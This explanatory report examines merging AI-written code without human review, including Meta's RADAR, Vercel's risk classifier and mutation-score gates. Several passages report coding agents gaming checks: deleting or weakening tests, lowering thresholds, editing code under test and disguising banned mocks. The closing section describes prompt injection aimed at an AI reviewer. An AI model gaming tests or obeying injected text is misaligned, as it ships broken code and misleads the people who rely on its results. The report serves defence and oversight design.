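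*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a failed hidden test doesn't prove an agent cheated, because an ordinary bug has the same effect. The difference hardly matters for a merge decision, since the code is wrong in both cases. Reward hacking may also depend on how well people set the task. In EvilGenie, a benchmark summarised in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), reward hacking was more common in ambiguous tasks and those with defective checks or expected answers.

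### Tests the agent cannot see or weaken

The easiest remedy is to have one agent write the tests from the task description before another agent, which cannot edit them, writes the code. The results from Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that this catches nearly twice as many faults, though still only 25% of a hard set. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test-writing models also did better with a plain-language description of the intended behaviour, but people still had to check the expected results.

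Teams can also hide tests from the agents. StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems, has gone furthest. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes its rule that humans neither write nor review the code. Instead, people write specifications and curate scenarios that describe what the finished software should do. The scenarios sit outside the codebase, where the agents can't see them during development, according to the blog rentierdigital, which credits Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, for documenting the practice. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls it striking that a security company treats human code review as an obstacle. Hidden scenarios become less useful over time, because each time an agent learns that its code has failed one and tries again,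 it gains a clue about what the scenario contains. People therefore have to keep writing new ones.

Existing tests also need protection, because an agent can get a change through by deleting a test, loosening an expected value or lowering the coverage threshold. The system used to train a small coding model in *FrogNano* (2026) undoes some of these edits by restoring its own copies of the graded test files before grading. A company can do much the same in CI by running the main branch's tests on the agent's change.

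Some changes have to edit old tests, though, because they alter behaviour on purpose. Software can't easily tell a necessary edit from a convenient one, so a person should approve any change that edits or removes an existing test, turns off a check or lowers a threshold. New tests can still merge without review. Common practice is closer to the reverse, since the maintainers studied by Agarwal and colleagues skipped review more readily for changes to tests than for bug fixes.

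The clothing-rental company airCloset has a rule of this kind. Tsuji (2026), the company's technology chief, explains in *Human-on-the-Loop* that AI reviews about 769 changes a month to an internal platform, where CI requires 90% coverage. A person must approve any change that relaxes a coverage threshold or a lint rule (an automatic check of code style and common errors), so the safeguard doesn't depend on somebody noticing the change. The same rule applies to credentials and operations on live data. A lowered threshold is easy to detect because it is one number in a settings file. A test that still runs but no longer checks much is harder to find. Mutation testing can help, because mutants that the old tests killed will start to survive.

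Instructions to the agent are a weaker protection. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, telling agents not to invent replacements for missing packages reduced the behaviour but did not end it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. In *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, Sharma and Garrote report that Salesforce's Agent Fabric team asked agents not to use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components that make tests easier to pass. This worked only some of the time, so the team made CI reject mocks. Sharma and Garrote warn that an agent may then write a thin wrapper that does the same job under another name. The team runs mutation tests to find tests that would pass on broken code, and adds end-to-end tests of the running system because no single check is enough.

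Agents can also strengthen weak tests, if something other than a model decides whether they have succeeded. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had one model write tests for four Python modules and a second write more tests to kill the surviving mutants. The second model killed 78% of the survivors on average (95% interval 59% to 94%), though four modules are a small sample. A second model from a different company seemed to do better than one from the same company, but a single run accounted for most of the difference. An earlier analysis had found a very large advantage for the other company's model, but this turned out to come from an output limit that cut off the same-company model's replies.

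### A mutation score as a condition for merging

No organisation appears to have published a rule that lets a change skip human review if its mutation score is high enough. Atlassian comes closest. It requires changes to the server code of Jira, its work-tracking program, to reach a set mutation score before they can merge, but does not present this as a replacement for human review. *Mutation testing agent validation*, by the consultancy VirtusLab, recommends killing more than 80% of mutants in high-risk code before tests written by agents enter the shared codebase.

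Atlassian's experience shows that agents can reach such a threshold. Atlassian (2026) reports that an assistant based on Rovo Dev, its commercial coding agent, raised the mutation scores of five Jira projects from between 56% and 84% to between 80% and 96%. Before engineers tightened its instructions, the assistant sometimes tried to edit the code under test, added checks that compared an object with itself, and wrote more tests than needed. Scores stalled at around 60% in classes that did too many things. A report for a large project could take more than ten minutes, so the team began to analyse one package at a time. Atlassian keeps a developer in charge of each step.

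A gate for automatic merging could borrow Google's method. When an agent submits a change, CI first runs the existing tests from the main version. A mutation tool then plants one fault in each changed line and runs the tests that cover it. If the tests catch too few faults, the agent gets a list of those they missed and may add tests, perhaps twice, before the change goes to a person. A change with 25 planted faults and two minutes of relevant tests for each needs 50 minutes of machine time, though the runs could finish in a few minutes in parallel. A thousand such changes a day would need about 830 machine-hours.

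The threshold is hard to set because most changes contain few mutants. Suppose a change has ten mutants, each with a 10% chance of being equivalent, and the tests kill all the others. A gate that requires a score of 100% would block this well-tested change 65% of the time. A gate that requires 80% would block it only 7% of the time, but it would also pass a change whose tests left two real gaps, one of which could be the discount at exactly 100. Letting the agent dismiss surviving mutants as equivalent would prevent these false blocks, but it would undermine the gate because the agent would be judging its own tests. A separate check like the one in ACH could do it instead, though its accuracy on rule-based mutants would need measuring first.

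Some changes also give the tool nothing to mutate. If an agent deletes the line that checks whether a user may open a record, no changed line remains to mutate, and the tests pass unless one of them covers that check. Edits to settings and package versions are similar. The gate should ask for human review when there are no mutants, because a rule that only requires zero surviving mutants would let all of these changes merge. Timeouts also need care, because many tools count a mutant as killed if the tests time out. A faulty test environment in which every run times out can therefore produce a score of 100% without a single failed assertion.

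An agent pushed to raise its mutation score can also write tests that check every internal detail of the code. These tests kill mutants, but they later fail on harmless edits, leaving maintainers to sort out the false alarms. Empty tests are less of a worry than under a coverage threshold, because a check that can't fail, such as comparing an object with itself, kills no mutants.

Refactorings suit a mutation gate best. The code should behave exactly as before, and the people or agents who wrote the existing tests didn't know about the change. If those tests alone kill nearly all the mutants in the rewritten lines, they would probably also have caught a simple mistake in the rewriting. For new behaviour, somebody has to decide what the right answer is, and a mutation score can't settle that. A company could still avoid most of the reading by asking a person to approve the expected results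 and leaving the code to the gate. In the discount example, the reviewer would see three lines, including one showing that a total of 100 becomes 90.

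## Meta: eligibility by source of change and predicted risk

In 2022 Meta wrote on its engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". In May 2026 Adams and colleagues published a paper on RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that had by then merged 331,720 changes at the company without waiting for a human reviewer. RADAR decides which changes qualify based on their source and a model's estimate of how likely they are to cause an incident, not on a mutation score.

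Meta justifies RADAR by the growth in code volume. Besides the 105.9% growth in lines per change, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51% in a year, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to coding agents. Multiplied together, the two increases give roughly three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some of this growth was company policy. People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*, which relies on Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that the division behind Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI tools in the first half of 2026.

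### Four sources of change

RADAR has separate rules for fixed-rule scripts, AI-written bulk edits, agents that follow standing instructions, and people.

A codemod is a program that makes the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to its successor. A deterministic codemod follows fixed rules, so it always makes the same edit to the same code. Meta vets the codemod once, and RADAR then accepts every change it produces, with no risk score, AI review or daily cap. Reading the rules carefully once is usually more useful than reading another edit after thousands of similar ones, but a mistake in the rules is repeated wherever they apply. This route therefore depends heavily on the original vetting and on the tests.

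In an AI codemod, a language model writes each edit, and the same instructions can produce different edits. Reviewing the instructions therefore can't show whether a particular edit is correct. Meta still reviews the codemod's configuration, but each change must then pass a set of checks called ACE (AI Commit Eligibility).

A runbook is a predefined set of instructions that RACER, a Meta system, uses to generate changes for recurring maintenance, such as removing dead code (code that nothing uses any more). Refactoring, simplification and dead code removal make up over 14% of all changes at Meta, and RACER automates many of them. A runbook has to qualify before its changes reach ACE. RADAR reviews 60 days of the runbook's record, enforces a daily cap and applies a denylist in addition to the standard exclusions. The caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes a day, which limits the damage from a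 faulty runbook. If nobody notices a problem for three days, the runbook can merge up to 30 bad changes at the lowest cap and 6,000 at the highest.

Changes by human authors go through two steps. The first, RADAR Verification, requires the author to be an engineer, data scientist or similar, or to have committed more than ten changes in the past year. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, so that somebody is responsible if the change fails, and interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days. RADAR rejects drafts, changes that a reviewer has already turned down, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. It then applies the risk score and an AI review. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards. The second step, RADAR Approval, applies stricter criteria to decide whether the change can skip that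 later review. Authors can always wait for a human review before merging.

RADAR expresses its risk limits as percentiles of Diff Risk Score, Meta's risk classifier. P5 admits only the 5% of changes that the classifier ranks as least likely to cause an incident. P20 raises that share to 20%, and P50 to 50%.

| Source | What Meta vets beforehand | Usual risk limit | AI review of each change | Daily cap |
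|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | The codemod | None | No | No |
| AI codemod | Its configuration | P20 | Yes | No |
| Agent runbook | The runbook and its 60-day record | P20, or P50 with an established safety record | Yes | 10 to 2,000 changes |
| Human author | Role, time at the company and on-call cover | P5 | Yes | No |

People face the strictest limit because their changes can be about anything. A runbook repeats one narrow job, so its past changes are a reasonable guide to its next one, but an engineer may fix a typo one day and redesign a payment form the next. The limits also vary between organisations within the company. One of them, OrgA in the paper, sets its limit for bots so loosely that the risk score has almost no effect, and relies on the AI review instead.

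### The checks on an agent's change

ACE has three layers, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person. One layer is a set of fixed rules that exclude open-source code, changes that need additional reviewers, and code within the scope of SOX, the American law on companies' financial controls. The rules also exclude changes from any source Meta has not admitted to the system. Meta admits only sources with a record of safe merges, few reverts and uncontroversial changes. Persuasive wording in a change cannot get it past these rules, but could get it past a language model's check.

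Next, the change's risk score must be within the limit for its source.

Finally, a language model reads the code. It looks for signs that a change is harmless, such as refactoring, dead code removal, extra logging, better error handling or updated tests. It also checks that the change doesn't touch business logic that needs human judgement. A change in the program's behaviour can still pass if the model finds it correct and low-risk. The change goes to a person if there is any sign of risk or if the confidence rating is below 8 out of 10.

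The model supplies that rating itself, so the threshold is useful only if changes rated 8 or more fail less often than the others. A model can misunderstand the purpose of an edit and still be confident about it. Counting test updates as a sign of safety is also questionable, because an agent can weaken a test. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had mutation-guided tests in production by October 2026. Those tests run the changed code, whereas this reviewer only reads it.

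RADAR merges an approved change after a set delay, which each organisation can adjust, unless a person rejects it first. Human review is therefore optional, and at RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviewed changes a day, people probably don't look at most changes before the delay ends.

### How Diff Risk Score works

Meta developed Diff Risk Score as an alternative to code freezes, which stopped engineers from merging anything during periods such as Black Friday, when an incident would be costly and fewer people were available to fix it. Meta first narrowed the freezes to files that experts listed as risky, but this still blocked harmless changes, such as an edit to a comment. It then used logistic regression, a statistical method that combines weighted predictors. The model had about a dozen, including the number of files changed, the author's experience with them and whether they had caused incidents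 before. It did not use the code itself as input, so it could also flag an edited comment.

The newer version is a Llama language model that Meta trained further on its own past changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes the method. Each training example ends in a label, 1 if the change caused an incident and 0 if it didn't. Given a new change and its title, summary and test plan, the model predicts the label. The risk score comes from the probabilities it assigns to 0 and 1.

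*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on past changes. It ranked the changes by risk and counted how many of those that caused incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest.

| Changes held back | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
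| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The score let Meta block only the riskiest changes during sensitive periods. Meta (2025) says that during a partner event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on the live systems. By then the company had found 19 uses for its risk tools.

RADAR uses the score in the opposite way, to find changes that need no reviewer. This is easier in one respect, because only about two changes in a thousand cause incidents, according to Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*. At that rate, more than 99% of the changes in the riskiest tenth are harmless, so using the score to flag risky changes raises many false alarms. But 99.8% of changes picked at random would also be harmless, so a low failure rate among approved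 changes doesn't show that the score works well. The share of all incidents caused by changes ranked as safe is a better test. In the 2024 data, the half ranked safest still caused 11% to 15% of incidents, depending on the model.

An engineer also can't tell from the score what is wrong with a change. To help, Liu and colleagues highlighted the parts of a change that the model weighted most heavily. In tests on changes that had caused outages, the top two blocks of code included the lines at fault 53.85% of the time and made up about a quarter of the changed lines. The highlighting could therefore save a reviewer some reading when RADAR sends a risky change to a person.

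### What a percentile limit controls

A percentile limit fixes the share of changes that qualify, not their number, so incidents can still increase as agents submit more changes. If changes across the company become riskier and Meta recalculates the percentiles from recent data, the safest half becomes riskier too.

A limit of P50 can also admit more than half of a source's changes. If the percentiles describe all changes at Meta, a runbook that only deletes dead code may have nearly all its changes in the safest half. This may partly explain how RADAR could approve about 60% of eligible changes after Meta set the limit at P50, even though the AI reviewer and the fixed rules also rejected some.

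In OrgA and its partner organisations, a runbook gets the P50 limit when Meta allowlists it for its established safety record. Other runbooks stay at P20. Changes from a runbook that fails the check on its 60-day record go to human reviewers, so a new runbook can build up a record while people still review its changes.

Because incidents are so rare, a short record without any is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. A runbook that merges ten changes a day will merge 600 in 60 days. If none of them causes an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 5 in a thousand, two and a half times the company-wide rate. (This is the upper end of a 95% interval, which is about three divided by the number of changes.) Meta would need to see about 1,500 changes without an incident to be fairly sure that the runbook was no worse than average. A runbook that merges 2,000 changes a day would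 reach that number within a day, though an incident may take longer to appear. Reverts and objections from reviewers usually come sooner and more often, so they are more useful for judging a small runbook.

Past results are also a weaker guide to how a runbook will perform after Meta changes the model that carries out its instructions, since the new model may handle them differently. A 60-day window at least excludes results from much older models.

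### What the safety figures show

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. The paper gives these as ratios, without the underlying counts. If other changes cause incidents at about the company-wide rate of two in a thousand, one fiftieth of that is 4 in 100,000, or about 13 incidents among the merged changes.

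Both ratios compare very different groups of changes. RADAR's rules are meant to pick the changes least likely to cause an incident, and the rest include changes the rules exclude as too risky or sensitive. The changes RADAR handles would therefore cause fewer incidents even if human review made no difference.

The paper's own illustration of the risk score, in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 200 of 100,000 changes cause incidents. The flagged 10,000 include 120 of these, or 12 per thousand, and the other 90,000 include 80, or about 0.9 per thousand. If people review only the flagged changes and prevent half of their incidents, the flagged changes still cause 6 incidents per thousand, nearly seven times the rate of the unreviewed ones. Somebody comparing the two groups could conclude that skipping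 review was safer, even though review prevented 60 incidents.

The illustration makes the risk score look better than the published tests do. The best model in 2024 caught about 42% of incidents in the riskiest tenth of changes, so those changes were about 6.6 times as likely as the rest to cause one. RADAR's limits are at the safe end of the ranking. There, the 2024 figures imply that the riskier half of changes has five to eight times the incident rate of the safer half, so selecting changes by risk score at P50 could account for a gap of about that size. The remaining factor of six to ten could come from stricter limits, the choice of narrow tasks, the exclusion of sensitive code, the AI review or a better risk score. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

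Selection could also explain why the gap is much smaller for reverts than for incidents. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, and engineers revert changes for many other reasons, including as a precaution.

The two rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, though RADAR merged only 62% of them. It is unclear what happened to the other 38%. If some never merged, they could not have caused incidents, and counting them makes the rates look better by a factor of up to 1.6. If people reviewed and merged them, the rates partly measure the results of human review.

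Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that the mix of eligible changes shifted as the system grew, and that the ratios are not causal estimates. They add that incident counts miss some faults, and that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several merge close together. They caution that Meta has unusually thorough automated testing and staged rollouts, so a company with weaker safeguards might get worse results from the same rules.

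A fairer test would take changes that pass every check and send a random half of them to a human reviewer anyway. Meta has run randomised trials of code review, but on its riskiest changes. Paraspatki and colleagues took more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5% and randomly assigned some of them an extra, well-qualified reviewer. The extra reviewer increased the proportion of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while review time rose by 0.45%. This is a fall in predicted risk, which doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents.

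A trial of RADAR would need to be far larger because its changes cause so few incidents. Meta would need about 590,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that skipping review had doubled the incident rate from 4 to 8 in 100,000. People would have to review 590,000 changes that RADAR had rated safe, which would take up the reviewer time that RADAR is meant to save. A trial that measured reverts could be smaller.

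### Moving the limit from P25 to P50

During the rollout, Meta relaxed RADAR's risk limit from P25 to P50. Afterwards, in the most recent week measured, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% of changes passed RADAR Verification. The results do not include the approval rate under the old limit, so the size of the increase is unknown.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser limit did not make RADAR less safe, but their evidence can't show this because they give only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,290 changes, without separate figures for before and after the limit was loosened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RADAR merged 300,000 changes under the old limit and 30,000 under the new one, and that 6 changes caused incidents in each period. The incident rate would have risen tenfold, from 2 to 20 in 100,000, but the combined rate would be 3.6 in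 100,000, still less than one fiftieth of two in a thousand.

The paper warns that new sources, model updates and altered checks may have coincided with the move from P25 to P50, so even separate figures might not isolate its effect. Meta could get a clearer answer by comparing changes between P25 and P50, which qualified only under the new limit, with those below P25. If the newly eligible changes caused incidents at, say, three times the rate of the others, the company could weigh that against the reviewing time saved.

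### Time saved and faults that reviewers would have missed

RADAR's effect on speed is also hard to tell from the paper, which reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%" compared with changes that people reviewed. A time cannot fall by more than 100%. The authors may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a fall of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be a fall of about 70%. They also report a 35% fall in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

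The comparison of times has the same weakness as the comparison of incidents, because simple changes would close sooner than complicated ones under any system. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time and so allows for a constant gap between them. This method works only if the groups would have followed the same trend without RADAR, and the paper doesn't specify the model in full. RADAR probably saves time, since its changes no longer wait for a person to become available, but the amount is uncertain.

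Experts examined every incident attributed to RADAR's changes and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This finding, reported in a footnote, is the best evidence on whether the lack of human review mattered. It avoids the problem of comparing different groups because it concerns only the changes that went wrong. It is also more striking because hindsight tends to make faults look obvious.

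Still, the experts were judging what an imagined reviewer would have done, and the paper doesn't describe how they decided. There were probably few incidents, too. If there were 13, a reviewer who catches a fifth of such faults would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The experts' verdict is compatible with the experiment in which reviewers found half of the planted problems, because any fault that reached users from RADAR had already passed the automated tests, and usually a risk score and an AI review too. Faults that survive those checks are likely to be harder for people to spot.

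Review also spreads knowledge of the code, and the authors analysed the network of people who review one another's work to study this effect. They conclude that losing some of this knowledge sharing is acceptable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review. For example, few colleagues need to know that an unused function was removed. They expect that the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more kinds of change.

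### An open-source version for PyTorch

RADAR excludes open-source code, but PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, has its own tool for approving changes automatically. In May 2026, the project planned to limit automatic approval to changes from maintainers who already had the right to approve edits to the files concerned (PyTorch, 2026). It aimed to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. At that time, it accepted no unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. By November the tool, called GreenLight, was approving maintainers' changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

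PyTorch bases eligibility on trust in the individual author because anyone can submit a change to a public project, whereas Meta can vet each automated source inside the company. A maintainer who submits an agent's work through GreenLight is still responsible for it under the project's rules. The PyTorch team described RADAR's approvals inside Meta as good but gave no figures.

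## Vercel: a three-phase trial in one large repository

Vercel, which hosts websites and develops the Next.js web framework, has a simpler scheme than Meta, which decides partly by where a change comes from. At Vercel, a language model reads every change, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and labels it high or low risk. Low-risk changes can merge without a human reviewer. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the company introduced the scheme and what happened. Vercel has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells an AI review agent and the gateway service that carries the classifier's requests.

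Vercel ran the trial in a monorepo, a single repository that holds several projects. It contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools, and receives more than 400 changes a week.

### Approvals without comments

Before the trial, every change needed a person's approval, and changes took 29 hours on average to go from ready for review to merged. Reviewers approved more than half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review was "already theater".

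Approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer missed anything, though, since engineers reverted only 1.7% of changes. It would be more useful to know how many of the reverted changes were approved without comment.

Vercel also distinguishes between alignment, which means agreeing on what to build and how, and verification, which means confirming that the result works. It argues that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification and that AI does this well. But its classifier estimates how much harm a change could do, not whether it works, so verification falls mainly to CI. A week earlier, Vercel's *Agent responsibly* had warned that passing CI was no longer proof of safety, because an agent can write a database query that passes every test and then reads every row of the live database. It recommended staged rollouts that reverse themselves automatically. Low-risk changes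 therefore depend heavily on the release process.

### A classifier with two labels

The classifier, one of Google's Gemini models, receives the edited lines, the title and the description. Vercel instructs it to rate changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as high risk. Interface changes, styling, documentation, tests, refactorings and features behind a switched-off feature flag count as low risk. Treating tests as low risk is as questionable here as at Meta.

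The model has to fill in a form in a fixed order, first quoting lines from the change as evidence, then explaining its reasoning, listing what changed and finally giving the risk level. Because a language model writes its output from beginning to end, this order lets the risk level depend on the evidence before it. If the risk level came first, the model would choose it and then write reasons to fit.

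Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and any change to a protected path needs approval from the path's listed owners. An agent could still avoid the file limit by splitting a large change into several smaller ones.

Each assessment costs about 5.4 cents, and the weekly bill is about $51. That implies roughly 940 assessments a week, more than two for each of 400 changes, probably because the classifier runs again when an author adds edits. Without a second check, an author could get a harmless version approved and then add something else. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a similar precaution. If administrators turn the feature on, GitHub's AI reviewer can give an approval that counts towards a repository's requirement, but new edits cancel it.

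Vercel's classifier labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. If the repository received 25 such changes a week, about two would get a low-risk label, although protected paths might stop some of those. False alarms were rare on simple changes, at 0.2% for styling and 0.4% for documentation. Phamous and colleagues give no figure for refactorings, which are harder to judge because they range from renaming a variable to rewriting a core component.

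Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards false alarms, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a risky change that nobody reads. The classifier also defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, which is compatible with that tuning because doubtful evidence can still count as high risk. But some changes are dangerous because of code elsewhere that depends on them. Suppose an agent tidies up a shared function that rounds numbers, and the new version rounds halves down instead of up. The edited lines contain no reference to money, so the classifier finds no evidence of risk to quote and labels the change low risk. If the billing code uses that function, some customers' invoices will now be wrong.

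The opposite default would send every change to a person unless there was evidence that it was harmless, for instance that it edited only style sheets. Fewer changes would skip review, but the rounding error would reach a reviewer.

Engineers can correct the classifier through an "Incorrect?" link on each assessment. Vercel reviews these reports and adds confirmed mistakes to the cases it uses to test the classifier. Engineers probably report wrong high-risk labels more often than wrong low-risk ones, because a high-risk label makes them wait for a reviewer, while a low-risk label lets them merge at once.

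### From silent labels to automatic approval

In the first phase, called observe mode, the classifier labelled every change, but the label was only an informational check and did not affect merging. Vercel's team compared the labels with its own judgement of the risk and spent about three weeks rewriting the classifier's instructions before the labels were accurate enough. If the team measured accuracy on the same changes it used to improve the instructions, the classifier would do somewhat worse on new ones.

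In the second phase, Vercel's agent posted the label and its reasons as a comment on each change so engineers could challenge them. In the third, the agent began to approve low-risk changes, and its approval satisfied the repository's rule that every change needs one. High-risk changes got a warning and still needed human review. Engineers could also request human review for their low-risk changes.

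Vercel decided before the trial that it would stop if the repository's revert rate went above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%, or if rollbacks, in which engineers reinstall the previous version, went above 7.2 a week. It would also stop if the team turned against the scheme, though Phamous and colleagues don't explain how they measured opinion. Setting limits in advance is valuable because a team that has invested in a system can usually find reasons to excuse a bad week.

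These limits were loose, however. The revert limit applied to all changes, so those that people still reviewed would dilute any harm from automatic merges. If 58% of changes merge automatically, their revert rate must rise by about 5.9 points (3.4 ÷ 0.58) to raise the overall rate by 3.4 points, from 1.7% to 5.1%. Low-risk changes that people reviewed had a revert rate of about 0.4%, so automatic merges would have had to reach about 6.3%, some 16 times that rate, before the trial stopped. At 400 changes a week, a 3.4-point rise in the overall rate means about 14 extra reverts a week.

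The rollback limit was tighter, since reaching it would have taken 4.8 extra rollbacks a week, or one for roughly every 48 automatic merges. (The limit was meant to be three times the baseline, which implies a baseline of 2.4 a week, but the baseline in the results is 2.8.) A separate revert limit for automatic merges would have given an earlier warning than either limit. Phamous and colleagues compare the revert rate of unreviewed changes with a 1% safety threshold, but don't list it among the stopping conditions.

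### No reverts in 671 changes

None of the automatic merges that skipped review was reverted, compared with two of the low-risk changes that people reviewed.

| | Low-risk, no human review | Low-risk, reviewed by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 671 | 513 |
| Reverts | 0 | 2 |
| Revert rate | 0% | 0.39% |
| 95% interval for the true rate | 0% to 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.4% |

These add up to 1,184 low-risk changes, 57% of which merged without review. The 58% in the article's title is supposed to be a share of all changes in the repository, including high-risk ones, so it can't describe the same period. It may be a share of low-risk changes, or come from later weeks when fewer authors asked for a review. If the true share of all changes was lower, the revert limit was even looser than calculated above.

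The true revert rate could still be as high as 0.45%, by the rule of thumb used above for Meta's runbooks (three divided by the number of changes). Phamous and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, the Wilson interval, which gives an upper limit of 0.57%. For two reverts in 513 changes, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1.4%. One revert among the 671 changes would have raised the upper limit to about 0.8%, and two would have raised it to about 1.1%, above Vercel's own 1% threshold.

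The two intervals overlap, so the trial can't show that skipping review is safer. If review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

The trial can't show that skipping review is exactly as safe, either. Phamous and colleagues write that it "made no measurable difference", but a trial of this size could easily miss a small one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that standard statistical tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but can show that it is smaller than some margin, which researchers should choose and justify. Here, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 percentage points in favour of skipping review to about 0.25 against it. The unfavourable end would mean one extra revert for every 400 unreviewed changes, or about one every 12 days at Vercel's volume.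 Many teams would accept that for marketing pages and internal tools.

This calculation assumes that the two groups were alike, but they probably weren't, because Vercel did not assign changes to them at random. The reviewed group consists of the 43% of low-risk changes that got a review although they didn't need one, and authors may have asked for help with the changes they were least sure about. That would make the unreviewed group look safer, as the selection of changes does at Meta. Also, 70% of the voluntary reviews produced no comments, so only about 150 of the 513 changes got any written feedback, and the trial mostly compared changes merged without approval with changes approved without comment.

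Reviewers asked for revisions to 0.9% of low-risk changes. If that is a share of the 513 that people reviewed, then at a similar rate reviewers would have asked for revisions to about 6 of the 671 unreviewed changes. If it is a share of all 1,184, the estimate is about 14. None of these led to a revert, so the problems may have been style or small faults that somebody fixed later.

The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions when a study reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. Vercel looked for reverts and rollbacks, which miss faults fixed in other ways. Phamous and colleagues don't give the length of the trial, but at 400 changes a week, 1,184 low-risk changes would take at least three weeks to accumulate. Some faults take longer to appear, such as Vercel's example of a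 cache (a temporary store of data) whose entries never expire, which grows unnoticed until the system holding it fails.

Vercel could have made a better comparison with data it already had. During the first two phases, people still had to review every change, including those the classifier labelled low risk. Vercel could have compared the revert rate of all low-risk changes in that period with the rate after enforcement, which was 2 in 1,184, or 0.17%. Authors' choices about whether to ask for review would not affect this comparison, although the code and the classifier's instructions would have changed between the two periods. A randomised trial would be cleaner but slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, Vercel would need about 5,800 low-risk changes in each group, which is more than half a year's work in this repository.

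### Faster merges and closer attention to risky changes

The average time to merge fell by 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9. Changes that skipped review took a median of half an hour, against 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. At the 90th percentile, unreviewed changes merged 58.3 hours sooner, so the scheme mainly removed the long waits. As at Meta, some of the gap exists because the unreviewed changes were simpler and would have merged sooner anyway.

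The number of changes each active author merged per week rose by 46%, from 2.6 to 3.8. Coding agents were producing more code over the same period, and there was no comparison repository, so automatic approval may have caused only part of the increase.

The busiest period for merges also moved from 2–4 p.m. to 6–10 p.m. Pacific time, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Phamous and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because engineers can merge when they finish instead of when a reviewer is online. The shift also makes faults more likely to reach users when few colleagues are around to notice or repair them.

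The scheme was meant to give people more time for risky changes, and there is some evidence that it did. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5. Large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for their first review, down from 24.7. Reviews of small high-risk changes became moderately more detailed. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, though the classifier's warning may explain part of that rise because it gave them a written reason for the label before they began reading. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with little or no scrutiny fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

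Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. With so few rollbacks, the fall could be chance. Only one involved an incident, which was caused by a change to the rules that redirect visitors from one web address to another, in code that runs before a page loads. The classifier had labelled that change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

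Phamous and colleagues credit the classifier with catching this change and say that the human let it through. The label was correct, but it meant only that this kind of change can do harm, which is also true of the many high-risk changes that cause no trouble. The incident is better evidence about the limits of human review than about the safety of skipping it, because the scheme relies on reviewers to stop faults in high-risk changes, and this reviewer missed one despite the warning.

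### Text that tries to sway the classifier

Software that approves changes after reading them can be misled by what it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model is supposed to treat only as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling an AI screening tool to approve it. Databases can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

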